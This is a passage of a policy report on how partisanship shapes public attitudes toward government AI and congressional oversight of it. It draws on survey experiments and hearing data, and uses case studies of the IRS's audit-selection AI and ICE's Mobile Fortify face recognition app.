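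Repeating the survey now would help separate these explanations. Schiff and colleagues thought Republicans' preference for sheriffs might have grown after the FBI searched Trump's Florida estate in August 2022. Since then, Trump has returned to office and put his own appointee in charge of the FBI. If Republicans simply like local control, they should still prefer the sheriff by a wide margin. If they were reacting to Democratic control of the executive branch, the margin should have shrunk, and Democrats should have moved toward the sheriff.

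The software's purpose did not change the average response, because the parties leaned in opposite directions. The table shows average support on the five-point scale among the strongest partisans.

| | Detecting officer misconduct | Predicting crime | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrats | 3.08 | 2.99 | −0.09 |
| Strong Republicans | 2.58 | 2.70 | +0.12 |
| Democratic lead | 0.50 | 0.29 | |

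Strong Republicans preferred software aimed at the public, and strong Democrats preferred software aimed at the police. But Democrats supported both uses more than Republicans did, and this gap was much larger than either preference. Democrats supported predictive policing more even though they rated the police about 16 points lower than Republicans did on a 100-point scale.

Schiff and colleagues suggest several reasons. Democrats at the time liked AI more in general, and criticism of predictive policing may have come mainly from academics and campaigners and had little support among ordinary Democrats. Democrats may also have preferred the risk of a biased algorithm to the risk of a biased officer. This last explanation closely resembles the one in *Ad Machina*, that people who distrust the humans in charge look to software for fairer decisions. The experiment can't confirm it, because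 participants never had to choose between software and an officer's own judgment.

The Democratic lead may well have disappeared by now. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) describes AI policy as largely bipartisan until 2022 and more contested since. In the Harris poll that Axios (2026) published in May, 40 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. The figures in the table depend on which party likes AI more, but the finding on sheriffs and the FBI doesn't, because it compares two agencies within each party.

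The third part of the scenario tests most directly whether people respond to risk or to politics. An agency that admits it can't use its software fully is a riskier user, but the admission had almost no effect on support or trust, for either the sheriff or the FBI. Trust did change with the identity of the agency. Every respondent had already read that the software might make errors and invade privacy, so another mild warning may have added little. A scenario in which the software had already harmed someone might have provoked a stronger reaction.

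### The same numbers with and without the AI label

In *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, Hemesath and Tepe (2025) describe a German experiment that varied whether people knew the results they were shown concerned AI. They tested whether people misread evidence about AI to suit their views, and which views were responsible. The views they examined were preferences on how strictly the government should regulate AI and general attitudes toward AI, such as finding it exciting or sinister.

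Respondents saw a table of results and chose which of two options had performed better. In one version, clerks processing parking permit applications left 348 applicants satisfied and 98 dissatisfied, while an AI system left 202 satisfied and 41 dissatisfied. The clerks satisfied more applicants, but the AI system had the higher satisfaction rate, at 83 percent against 78, so respondents had to compare rates to answer correctly. Other respondents saw the figures swapped, so that the clerks did better. The rest saw the figures labeled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B", which gave them no reason to favor either one. This study had 1,692 respondents. A second, with 2,464, used similar tables about the safety of self-driving cars and predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend.

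Attitudes toward AI distorted people's answers in all three cases. On parking permits, compared with people who saw the neutral labels, respondents were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the correct answer when it strongly matched their attitudes, and more than 20 points less likely when it went strongly against them. On reoffending, unwelcome results made people do worse, but welcome ones didn't make them do better.

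Preferences about regulation mattered much less. They made almost no difference on parking permits, and the slight effect on self-driving cars is doubtful because the neutral tables also produced a trend, in the opposite direction. The clear exception was reoffending, where people were up to 15 points less likely to find the correct answer when it conflicted with their views on regulation.

This exception may exist because crime is already a political subject and parking permits are not. Jacobson and colleagues, who studied AI laws in American states, similarly describe AI becoming more partisan as it was attached to subjects already associated with one party. Hemesath and Tepe are cautious on this point because they didn't measure people's views on crime or trust in government. They found no substantial differences by political ideology.

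The study's measure of regulatory preferences was also weak. The researchers had planned to combine several questions, but the answers correlated so weakly that they kept only one. A different question, on whether individuals should judge AI's benefits and drawbacks for themselves, produced stronger effects, particularly on reoffending. So the study may understate the role of political views.

The task was also hard. On parking permits, respondents chose correctly 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Attitudes can affect answers more when many people are guessing, so an easier presentation might have reduced the bias.

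The experiment didn't mention a party or an administration, and it took place in one country, where trust in government is relatively high. It can't show whether partisan control changes how people judge government AI, but it does show that people can be biased about AI itself when they judge a government system, before they know who runs it. A survey that varies the administration has to account for this bias, which it can do by comparing the same AI system under two presidents so that the AI label stays constant.

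### AI as a tool in the other party's hands

*Ad Machina* and the study by Cornil and colleagues concern AI that could weaken the other side, either by taking a decision away from its appointee or by unsettling a policy it favors. Government agencies, however, usually keep control of the decision and use AI to make it faster or on a larger scale. A Democrat who would rather have software than a Trump appointee set interest rates could, without contradiction, object to software that a Trump appointee uses to find immigrants. In both cases the Democrat wants Trump's officials to have less power.

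This suggests that AI gains support when it would replace the other party's officials and loses support when they would use it. Researchers have tested the first claim, but the evidence for the second is indirect and includes the Republican distrust of the FBI in Schiff and colleagues' survey. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared people's reactions to an AI system when told that the Trump or the Biden administration was using it.

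Some experiments come close to changing only the political setting. Gunderson, in *Facial Recognition & Sponsorship*, tests whether support for AI in policing depends on whether the sponsor is governmental or private, but leaves out party. David Karpa, in *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening*, describes a survey experiment on a system that would combine face recognition, video surveillance and government databases to catch lawbreakers. The scenario named no administration. Among Americans who read that the system could identify people at unauthorized protests, about 41 percent approved, with little difference between liberals (43 percent) and conservatives (40 percent). Karpa suggests that Democrats may have been thinking of the Capitol attack and Republicans of Black Lives Matter protests, so each side may have imagined the system being used against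 the other. Now that ICE uses face recognition, the same question would probably divide the parties far more.

The best test of distrust toward the other party's government comes from a study of agricultural policy rather than AI. Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, used a policy that the Trump and Biden administrations had both defended with the same science. Under Trump, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed farmers to spray citrus trees with antibiotics against a crop disease, and under Biden it defended the practice in court. The researchers recruited 5,566 Democrats and gave most of them the agency's arguments for the spraying. Half of this group read that the arguments came from the EPA under Trump, and half that they came from the EPA under Biden. Each participant in this group also saw a photo of the president named.

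Of the respondents who read about Biden's EPA, 28.6 percent wanted the spraying to stay legal, compared with 21.1 percent of those who read about Trump's, a proportional drop of 26 percent. Trust in the agency's scientific evaluation was also lower in the Trump version, although the evidence was identical. Respondents could also split a one-dollar bonus with a nonpartisan group that opposes the spraying, and they gave the group 39.4 percent of the money in the Trump version and 34.3 percent in the Biden version. Naming the EPA instead of "the relevant regulatory agency" made no difference, so people weren't reacting to the EPA's own reputation.

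The distrust didn't show up in a separate survey three days later, which was disguised as a study of grocery shopping. The two groups were willing to pay about the same for an orange juice gift card. A citizen might likewise tell a pollster that they distrust an agency's AI and still use the service it runs.

The experiment included no Republicans, because the survey platform had too few of them, so it can't show whether they would react as strongly to Biden's name. It also can't show how much of the difference came from hostility to Trump and how much from loyalty to Biden, because the comparison group read neither side's arguments. The experiment concerned the approval of a farm chemical. The effect could be larger for surveillance, such as searching for a person's face in a database, where the citizen is the target and the purpose depends heavily on who gives the orders.

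*Artificial (Partisan) Intelligence?* found that people were also less likely to use an AI system if they thought its developers had different politics from their own. The researchers attributed this to a bias toward one's own group, and found that neither doubts about the system's accuracy nor differences in trust explained the effect. But participants were choosing whether to use a system, and people rarely have that choice when an agency uses AI on them.

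Researchers could follow the approach that *Ad Machina* and *Politics of Food* suggest and find an AI system that both the Biden and Trump administrations used for the same purpose, perhaps in the federal AI use case inventories. Each respondent would read that the system was used under either Biden or Trump, and the sample would need enough Republicans to compare the parties. Ideally the system would be obscure. Most people already associate face recognition at ICE with Trump, for example, so attributing it to Biden would confuse them.

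A system can be both a replacement and a tool. When the IRS uses software to choose which tax returns to audit, individual employees lose some discretion, but the agency's leaders still decide what the software looks for. A Republican under a Democratic president might welcome the limit on employees and fear the leaders' control. How people weigh the two probably depends on whose description of the software they hear. An agency will tend to present it as a check on human bias, while a legislator investigating the agency has a strong incentive to present it as a weapon.

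## How Congress decides what to investigate

Before a legislator can attack or defend an AI system, someone in Congress has to learn about it and decide it deserves attention. Party influences that decision, but so do committee assignments, constituents and the number of staff. Political scientists have measured these influences in more than a century of hearings and thousands of letters. Hardly any of that work concerns AI, so a forecast for AI has to start from how Congress treats federal agencies in general.

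### From a complaint to an answer

In *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*, MacDonald and McGrath (2016) report a congressional committee staff director's account of an inquiry that began with a phone call. A nurse called the staff director to say that a drug built up to toxic levels in patients with poor kidney function and that its label did not mention the danger. She chose that committee because one of its members came from her state and was known in health care. The staff director pressed the Food and Drug Administration, which resisted for a while and then changed the label. According to the staff director, some patients had died, and the agency feared the committee because of its other investigations.

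Every inquiry starts with a sign of a possible problem, such as the nurse's call, a press report, a leaked document or an audit. Party can matter even at this stage, because people tend to take complaints to politicians they expect to sympathize. A taxpayer angry about audit software will probably go to a Republican, and a lawyer for immigrants to a Democrat, though the nurse chose whom to call by state.

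Next, a member or a committee has to take up the complaint. Hall and Miler (2008) stress that individual legislators choose whether to do this, and that scholars know far less about that choice than about the formal rules for controlling agencies. Party probably matters most at this point, because the opposing party has more reason than the president's own party to pursue a complaint that embarrasses the president.

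The member then chooses a tool. Private calls and letters take little work, and any member can use them, while only the majority can schedule an official hearing or issue a subpoena. In an interview with MacDonald and McGrath, a former House staff director guessed that each hour of hearing took a hundred hours of staff time, which helps explain why committees rely so much on letters. Reynolds and Gode (2021), in *Divided Government, Disruptive President*, found that 63 percent of the letters House committees sent in 2019 and 2020 concerned oversight of the executive branch, compared with 22 percent of their hearings. They counted only letters signed by a committee or subcommittee chair, which leaves out letters the minority party sent alone. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, concludes from new data that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars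 had assumed.

Finally, the agency decides whether to cooperate, and it has more reason to do so when the president's allies are asking. Reynolds and Maehr found that agency officials made up 43 percent of witnesses at the Democratic House's oversight hearings under Trump and 51 percent under Biden. Some of Trump's officials refused to appear, but committees investigating an opponent may also prefer to hear from outside critics. An agency that keeps refusing can outlast the inquiry. The House tax committee asked for Trump's tax returns in April 2019 and could not release them until December 2022, in the last days of the Democratic majority.

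### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) gave political science its standard terms for how Congress finds out about problems. In police-patrol oversight, Congress looks for problems itself, typically by reading agency documents, commissioning studies, observing programs in the field and holding hearings (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, 2020). In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups watch the agencies and complain when something goes wrong. Patrols are expensive, and much of what they examine turns out to be fine. Alarms leave most of the watching to people who already have a reason to do it, so a Congress that does few routine checks isn't necessarily neglecting its job.

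In police-patrol oversight of AI, Congress would choose systems from the federal inventory and ask for their test results before anyone had complained. In fire-alarm oversight, members respond to problems that others have raised, as Democratic senators did when they wrote to ICE about Mobile Fortify after reading press reports.

Alarms have become the more common trigger for major investigations. Paul Light, a scholar of public administration, counted major investigations by Congress and presidents from 1945 to 2012. According to Brookings (2016), alarms prompted 20 of them before the Watergate scandal and 35 after it, while the number prompted by routine checks held fairly steady. The later period is longer, at about 40 years against fewer than 30, so investigations prompted by alarms became only slightly more frequent per year, and those prompted by routine checks became rarer.

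Complaints can alert Congress to a harmful AI system only if someone notices the harm, connects it to the software and knows whom to tell. Suppose a program wrongly flags 2 percent of honest benefit claimants as suspicious, but 6 percent of those who apply in Spanish. Among 10,000 honest claimants who apply in Spanish, it flags 600 instead of 200. None of the 600 can tell whether the program would have flagged them if they had applied in English. Each sees a delayed payment and perhaps a letter that doesn't mention software. The pattern is visible only to someone who compares the two groups in the agency's records.

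Some errors produce no complaints. If audit-selection software fails to flag a tax cheat, the cheat won't report it, and the cost is spread across too many other taxpayers for any of them to notice.

When errors are hard to see, the alarm is most likely to come from someone who handles many cases, as the nurse did. For benefits software, that might be a caseworker or a legal aid lawyer with a dozen similar clients. If no one like that notices, Congress has to patrol for errors itself, which for an AI system takes staff who can obtain test data and understand it. Legislators have little political reason to fund a patrol that may find nothing worth announcing.

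### Why hearings multiply under divided government

The longest record of congressional investigations is in Kriner and Schickler's book *Investigating the President*, which covers nearly 13,000 days of hearings from 1898 through 2014. (Their article for Good Authority, a political science site, gives nearly 12,000.) They found that Congress investigated the executive branch more when the president's opponents were in the majority. According to *Who polices the administrative state?*, the political scientist Kenneth Lowande's article for LegBranch, there were 44 more days of investigations when different parties held the House and the presidency than when one party held both.

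If that figure is for a two-year Congress, the comparable average is about 220 days for the House and Senate together (13,000 days divided by 59 Congresses). The increase would then be about a fifth of the average, which is large enough to matter, but most of the investigating would have happened anyway.

The effect of party has changed over time. Between the late 1930s and the 1970s, Congress regularly investigated presidents of the majority's own party, partly because each party contained members who disagreed with its leaders. The Democratic senator J. William Fulbright, for example, held critical hearings on Lyndon Johnson's war in Vietnam. Kriner and Schickler found that in the polarized decades before 1937 and since 1981, the president's allies routinely ignored calls for serious investigations. The 44-day average combines these periods, so it may understate the effect of party today.

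Investigations can hurt a president, which gives opponents a reason to hold them and allies a reason not to. Kriner and Schickler (2014) compared more than 3,500 hearings into alleged executive misconduct from 1953 to 2006 with monthly polls and found that presidential approval fell as the number of hearing days rose. Because unpopular presidents also attract investigations, they tried to isolate the effect of hearings by using the number of days Congress sat each month, which affects how many hearings it can hold but has no obvious direct effect on approval. In their survey experiment, an accusation did more damage when it came from a congressional committee than when it had no link to Congress.

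The data included another 9,761 oversight hearings without a specific allegation of misconduct, and those had no effect on presidential approval. A hearing that accuses an agency of spying with AI could therefore lower the president's approval, while a hearing on how the agency measures its software's error rate probably would not. An opposition party that wants to weaken the president has a clear reason to prefer hearings that allege misconduct.

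Parker, a political scientist at Montana State University, argues that majorities investigate to protect their party's brand, and that neither patrols nor alarms explain what they choose to investigate. That is probably too strong, since a scandal needs some facts to start from, and those often come from an alarm. But his argument helps explain why different majorities respond differently to the same alarm.

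The evidence is less consistent for the Senate. Parker and Matthew Dull studied investigations from 1947 to 2004 and found that divided government made them longer and more frequent in the House but not in the Senate, according to LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond* (2014). Lowande and Peck (2017), in *Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection*, did find an effect in the Senate, but only after the Seventeenth Amendment gave voters, instead of state legislatures, the power to choose senators. The two studies cover different years and may count investigations differently, so it is safer to expect an effect in the House than in the Senate.

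Committees also need staff to investigate. Reynolds and Maehr report research showing that committees hold more hearings under divided government, but that this increase disappears when a committee has few staff. A thorough inquiry can also be expensive. The committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol reported spending about $11.8 million in 2022, compared with an average of $8.3 million for other House committees, even though it had only one subject to investigate.

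### Private letters and friendly agencies

Hearings are only the public part of oversight. In *Who Polices the Administrative State?*, Lowande (2018) used freedom of information requests to collect the correspondence logs of 16 agencies, which recorded around 50,000 contacts from individual members of Congress between 2007 and 2011. Barack Obama succeeded George W. Bush during that period, and his appointees moved some agencies further left than others. If ideology drove this kind of oversight, Republicans should have written more to the agencies that moved left, and Democrats less.

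In any one Congress, a member had about a 36 percent chance of contacting a given agency. A typical increase in the ideological distance between the two barely changed that chance, and the largest effect compatible with the data was an increase of 0.7 percent. Members wrote to agencies that their committees supervised, and they wrote about the interests of their districts. Poorly performing programs also drew more contacts.

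The logs contain many kinds of contact, from help for constituents to support for grant applications, so a partisan pattern in the angriest letters could be hard to see in the total. The study also covers only one change of president, and the parties have grown further apart since. Still, with 50,000 contacts, a strong partisan effect on everyday correspondence would have been hard to miss.

MacDonald and McGrath found another exception to the rule that the president's opponents do the investigating. From 1947 to 2010, a party that had just won both the presidency and Congress held about 85 more days of oversight hearings a year than one that had controlled both for some time, a difference equal to 28 percent of the yearly average. For whole chambers, this increase was about as large as the one under divided government, but it was smaller when they analyzed individual committees.

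MacDonald and McGrath's explanation is that a new majority wants to undo what the previous president's agencies did, and friendly officials will follow its instructions. For example, under Ronald Reagan, an appointee at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sharply cut enforcement of discrimination law without any change to the law or the formal rules. A later committee could, without passing a bill, ask a friendly successor to reverse the cut. In a second data set, covering 62 agencies from 1999 to 2011, committees in these periods held 9 percent more hearings with agencies that shared their politics than with neutral or opposed ones. MacDonald and McGrath say they have no direct evidence that agencies changed policy as a result.

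Software is especially easy to steer this way because an agency's leaders can often change what a program searches for without new legislation. A friendly committee might hold a hearing on audit-selection software to get more use out of it.

| Study | What it counted | Years | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kriner and Schickler | Days of hearings investigating the executive branch | 1898–2014 | 44 more days when the president's opponents hold the House |
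| MacDonald and McGrath | Days of oversight hearings | 1947–2010 | About 85 more days a year when one party has newly won both branches |
| Lowande | Members' contacts with 16 agencies | 2007–2011 | Ideological distance has almost no effect |

These findings fit together if legislators behave differently depending on who is watching and what they want. Public accusations can lower the president's approval, so opponents make them and allies avoid them. Private letters about a veteran's delayed appointment don't embarrass anyone and may help a voter, so members of both parties write them. Hearings with a friendly agency can change policy, so they are worth holding when there is a lot of policy to change.

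Lowande calls the role of publicity a hunch because he had no direct evidence for it. The study of the Seventeenth Amendment supports the hunch. Senators began to investigate along party lines once voters elected them directly, as one would expect if the public audience creates the partisan incentive.

Lowande notes that private letters sometimes reveal systemic problems that legislators can solve only by working together. But if 40 members each ask an agency privately about one constituent's suspended benefits, each may get that person's payment restored without any of them learning that the same program suspended benefits for all 40.

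### What to expect for AI from January 2027

Republicans held the presidency and both chambers in 2025 and 2026, so this research predicts few accusatory hearings about the administration's AI. Rapallo writes that Republican members were widely criticized in 2025 for failing to investigate the administration. The burst of oversight that MacDonald and McGrath found was larger the longer the other party had held the presidency, and it was not statistically significant after a single four-year term like Biden's, so it would not necessarily have made up for the lack of such hearings. Democrats could still write letters, and they did so about ICE's face recognition and other subjects.

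Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. They had won 258 of the 435 House seats by November 22, according to CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* (2026). *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that they will also hold at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats after taking seven from Republicans. Trump's term runs until January 2029, leaving one Congress of divided government.

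The most confident prediction is that House hearings on AI in immigration enforcement will increase sharply. In 2019 and 2020, under Trump, the last Democratic House held 29 oversight hearings and sent 81 oversight letters on immigration, by Reynolds and Gode's count. In the next two years, under Biden, it held 7 hearings and sent 6 letters, by Reynolds and Maehr's count. In 2019 alone, before the pandemic, it sent 35 letters. Some of the drop must reflect differences between the two presidents' policies, but the counts don't show how much was due to policy and how much to party loyalty. Either way, a Democratic House will scrutinize immigration agencies much more under Trump than under a Democratic president.

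Software that scores benefit claims or selects tax returns for audit is less likely to get closer attention. Its errors attract little notice, and examining it takes technical staff and offers little chance to damage the president. Committees with spare staff may examine it anyway, and a striking leak could make scrutiny more likely. But if the new majority simply holds more hearings, most of the additional ones will probably cover systems already in the news.

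The Senate is harder to predict. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether divided government affects its oversight, and its committees also spend time on the president's nominees. In more than 80 percent of months in 2021 and 2022, nominations took up a larger share of Senate hearings than executive oversight did. The nomination workload was lighter in 2022, the second year of the president's term, so it may leave more room for AI oversight in 2027.

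Lawmakers' private contacts with agencies should change least. A member of either party whose constituents lose benefits because of a faulty program has the same reason to call the agency in 2027 as in 2026. If AI systems cause many individual problems of this kind, the problems may appear in agencies' correspondence logs before they come up in any hearing.

Democrats should also expect the administration to resist. If an agency refuses in early 2027 to comply with a subpoena for test results, and the court fight takes as long as the one over Trump's tax returns, it will last until late 2030, well after he leaves office. Committees that want evidence in time will do better with other sources, such as contractors, former officials or leaks.

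The clearest test of the theory will come if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028 and the party keeps Congress. Kriner and Schickler's findings imply that Democratic committees would then lose much of their interest in ICE's AI and Republicans would find new reasons to object to it, even if the agency kept the same software.

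## The IRS, ICE and their suppliers: cases where scrutiny came from one party

Control of the IRS has already passed from one party to the other, as control of ICE would under a Democratic president. Jim Jordan and Harriet Hageman opened their inquiry into the IRS's AI ten months before Joe Biden left office. Republicans have held the House ever since, and Jordan kept his committee chair and subpoena power after Donald Trump returned. If the software itself worried them, they could have continued the inquiry, and a friendly administration would probably have given them more answers.

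### What the 2024 inquiry rested on

In September 2023, the IRS announced that it would use AI to find where wealthy people shield their income. It planned to audit 75 large partnerships, with average assets of more than $10 billion, picked with the help of an AI tool, according to Government Executive's *House GOP members want info on IRS’ alleged AI ‘financial surveillance’*. The claim that the agency was also watching ordinary people's bank accounts did not come from that announcement.

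On February 21, 2024, the conservative filmmaker James O'Keefe posted a video on X that appears to show an official in the IRS's criminal investigation unit describing a new AI system. The official says the system examines every tax return and bank statement and can see how much money each American has in the bank. Asked whether this was constitutional, he replied, "I doubt it." He also said that the system could access the information of every company in the world, and that the Justice Department and the "Inspector General" controlled it, not the IRS. An inspector general would not normally run a tax enforcement system, so the official may have been exaggerating or guessing.

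In the House Judiciary Committee's full letter, O'Keefe's post is the only source for the surveillance system. Jordan and Hageman's other evidence was a Treasury press release about software that catches check fraud. The Treasury credited the software and a "strong partnership" with law enforcement for several arrests. Jordan and Hageman took the partnership as a sign that agencies were cooperating on surveillance, but the office that runs the software isn't part of the IRS. They asked for documents going back to January 2021 and an interview with the official. The IRS replied that it used AI to find signs of tax evasion, and that any suggestion it was monitoring everyday taxpayers was "completely false."

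The evidence was thin, but the committee was already investigating the subject. Jordan had been writing to banks since May 2023 as part of an investigation into federal surveillance of Americans' finances, and the committee published a staff report on that surveillance two weeks before the IRS letter. So the inquiry fits an existing concern about financial privacy as well as a wish to embarrass Biden.

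A Republican bill from the same month, proposed by Reps. Clay Higgins and Eric Burlison, dealt with audits more directly. It would have limited audits based on AI analysis and required an IRS investigator to start every investigation of a taxpayer. Because it would have bound the IRS under presidents of both parties, the bill is better evidence of concern about the technology than a letter that only Biden's appointees had to answer.

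The inquiry seems to have ended without a result. In December 2024 the subcommittee that ran it published a 17,000-page staff report. The announcement of the House Judiciary Committee's *Final Report* (2024) lists the subcommittee's achievements, including a change of policy at the IRS (probably the end of unannounced field visits, which the subcommittee investigated in 2023), but doesn't mention the agency's AI. The report itself may discuss it, but the committee publicized no findings on AI, and there is no public sign that Jordan or Hageman returned to the subject after January 2025.

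### What the software does, and how fast its use grew

In the same month, Pascrell, a Democrat, warned GAO that AI might pose risks to the quality and fairness of tax administration and asked for periodic briefings. His request accused no one of wrongdoing. GAO's auditors began in April 2024 and finished in March 2026, by which time Pascrell had died and his party was in opposition. Their report is the most detailed public account of the IRS's AI.

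GAO found that in most of the systems that look for tax evasion and fraud, the AI gives each return or report a risk score or recommends an audit, and an IRS official then decides whether to go ahead. The models learn from past audit results, so they need a steady supply of new audits to stay accurate. According to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk*, the IRS keeps its selection criteria secret so that cheats can't plan around them, and it has aimed its models mainly at large corporations, complex partnerships, wealthy people and owners of digital assets. The secrecy also prevents taxpayers from checking why the software picked them.

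GAO counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025, up from the 10 that the agency listed in August 2022. Much of the rise is due to late reporting. Of the 126 uses, 84 began after June 2022, so the other 42 already existed when the agency listed 10. The number of uses therefore roughly tripled, not counting any that the IRS has since dropped. In June 2025, 77 of the 126 were still in development, and 18 of the 43 that dealt with tax compliance and fraud were in operation.

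The public sees about half of the list, or 61 uses. GAO found that the other 65 were research projects or too sensitive to publish. Even the internal list omitted several tools that the criminal investigation unit used to gather online information for building cases, and the unit's officials said they planned to add seven more entries.

That is the unit in O'Keefe's video. GAO described nothing like a system that reads every bank account, but PYMNTS reported that the unit uses AI tools, including some from the data company Palantir, to process suspicious activity reports, which banks must file when a transaction looks criminal. So investigators do run software on information from banks, but they get it through a channel the law provides, and it is a small part of what banks hold. Jordan and Hageman's question about what this unit did with AI was fair, but their evidence was poor. GAO got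 closer to an answer by asking a general question and spending two years on it.

### After January 2025

Democrats became much more critical of the IRS's AI once Trump took office. In May 2025 they asked the agency's inspector general to investigate DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, after press reports that it was working with Palantir on a single connection to all IRS data. In June ten Democrats argued in a letter to Palantir, quoted in Nextgov's *Democrats press Palantir about reported creation of IRS ‘mega-database’*, that a searchable "mega-database" of tax returns shared among agencies would be a "surveillance nightmare" and would make it easier for Trump to spy on his enemies.

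This is close to what Jordan and Hageman had alleged 15 months earlier. In both cases, legislators feared that the government was using new software to search Americans' financial records and pass them to law enforcement without following the law. Both groups relied on the press, and the accused denied the allegations each time. The Democrats had better evidence because they could cite *New York Times* reporting on particular contracts and Trump's March 2025 order telling agencies to share data. Yet the Republicans who had been alarmed by a hidden-camera video did not publicly take up the matter.

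Later letters were about whether the AI worked. In December 2025 Moore and DelBene (2025), two House Democrats, asked how the IRS was using AI to convert the 1960s code that manages individual taxpayers' records, and what this meant for privacy and accuracy. GAO's report partly supports their concern. Treasury's chief information officer told GAO about a new AI tool for updating old code, and said he had not consulted the IRS's AI governance team about the new efforts.

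In January 2026 Ron Wyden, the ranking Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent with eight other Democrats and the independent Angus King. Bessent had claimed that better technology and "this AI boom" would make up for the loss of auditors. The senators asked him for any tests showing that AI tools improved results in complex cases compared with auditor-led examinations. They also feared that audits would shift toward poorer people, whose returns are easier to check by mail. The IRS was already examining 0.7 percent of low-income returns that claimed the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, but only 0.02 percent of partnership returns.

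In 2024 Republicans worried that AI would make the IRS too powerful, while in 2026 Democrats worried that it would make the IRS too weak to audit the rich. Each position follows from what the party has long wanted from tax enforcement, so policy explains part of the difference, apart from any dislike of the president.

The agency had also changed a good deal. The staffing figures in the first row below come from PYMNTS and the rest from GAO.

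| | Before Trump's return | After it |
|---|---|---|
| IRS employees | About 103,000 in January 2025 | About 77,000 in May 2025 |
| AI uses in the internal inventory | 107 in December 2024 | 126 in June 2025 |
| Central review of AI projects | Required under the 2024 policy | Suspended in March 2025; expert review of high-impact uses restored in February 2026 |
| Checks on the quality of inventory entries | Introduced in 2024 | Suspended in early 2025 |
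| AI governance team | Created in 2024 | Lost more than three-quarters of its staff and contractors |

In November 2026 the IRS's inspector general found that the agency's headcount was in line with historical levels, but that rapid cuts had driven out many experienced people, according to *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026). One official told GAO that the IRS might no longer deploy a model for ranking returns to audit, because it might have nobody to do the audits.

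A Republican who feared aggressive audits therefore had less reason to worry in 2026 than in 2024, whoever was president. That could explain some of the silence, but not much, because Jordan and Hageman had complained about access to financial records without legal process, and the IRS gave them more to ask about on that subject after January 2025. It suspended central review of its AI projects, and in April it agreed to give immigration authorities information about taxpayers suspected of being in the country illegally. Loyalty to the new administration, or trust in its intentions, explains the Republicans' silence better than any change in the software.

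The Democrats' record is more mixed. Pascrell did ask for scrutiny under Biden, but mildly, as one would expect from an ally. Some of the problems Democrats complained about in 2026 also existed under Biden. The senators cited evidence that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at three to five times the rate of others, but the source was a 2023 letter from Biden's IRS commissioner, who had promised to fix the problem.

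Watchdogs kept working after the change of party. *IRS Could Leverage Examination Results*, a May 2025 report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), recommended that the IRS use audit results to monitor and improve the AI that selects returns. A second TIGTA report, in September 2026, bears directly on what Wyden's group had asked. It found testing documents for only one of the five AI uses it examined, according to *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026). IRS managers said they had checked the data for their AI but had not made documenting those checks a priority. Five uses is a small sample, and missing paperwork doesn't prove that a model is bad, but an agency that can't produce its tests can't show skeptics in either party that the software works. The IRS promised to complete impact assessments for its high-impact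 systems by November 2026, seven months after the government-wide deadline.

### Mobile Fortify: what the app does

No such before-and-after comparison exists for Mobile Fortify, because the press discovered it only in June 2025 and no Democratic administration is known to have used it. The record consists of a long series of complaints from Democrats and a new use for an old system.

An officer points a phone at someone's face or fingers. The app sends the image to a system that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) normally uses to check people entering or leaving the country. If the system finds a match, the officer sees the person's name, nationality, date of birth, immigration file number and whether a judge has ordered their deportation. According to 404 Media's *Congress Pushes DHS for Details on ICE’s New Facial Recognition App*, which describes the user manual, the app also links databases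 from the State Department, CBP, the FBI and individual states. One feature, the "super query," searches several of them at once for people, vehicles, addresses, phone numbers and firearms.

The manual gave the size of the image bank as 200 million. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) puts the number of face images in the databases behind the app at more than 1.2 billion. The two figures may not conflict, since the larger one may include several pictures of the same person or images that the app doesn't search.

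The size of the search matters for accuracy. At an airport gate, a system can compare a traveler with photographs of the few hundred people booked on the flight. On the street it doesn't know whom to expect and has to search everyone on file. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the software mistakes one stranger for another once in 100 million comparisons:

- Checking a passenger against 300 photographs would produce a false match for about one passenger in 333,000.
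- Checking a passerby against 200 million photographs would produce two false matches, on average, for every person scanned.

Engineers can set a stricter threshold to reduce false matches, but then the system misses more of the people it should find. Poor lighting and awkward angles make both kinds of error more common, so a good record at airports doesn't show that the app is reliable on a sidewalk.

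No official error rate for street use appears to be public. Three House Democrats noted in a letter to the homeland security secretary that ICE deployed the app while it was still in beta testing. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that the app has made mistakes and that officers have used it on American citizens. Illinois and Chicago alleged in a lawsuit that ICE had used the app more than 100,000 times by January 2026, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*. At that volume, each percentage point of false matches would mean about 1,000 wrong identifications.

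People cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the image for 15 years, even if the person is a citizen or permanent resident, according to an internal privacy analysis cited by the privacy group EPIC (2025). A wrongly identified citizen's image could therefore stay in the system long after the officer lets them go.

### What Democrats asked for and what they got

The three House Democrats, Bennie Thompson, Lou Correa and Shri Thanedar, asked what legal basis ICE had for using the app away from the border, how accurate it was and what training officers received. Like the senators who wrote in September 2025, they could not compel a reply.

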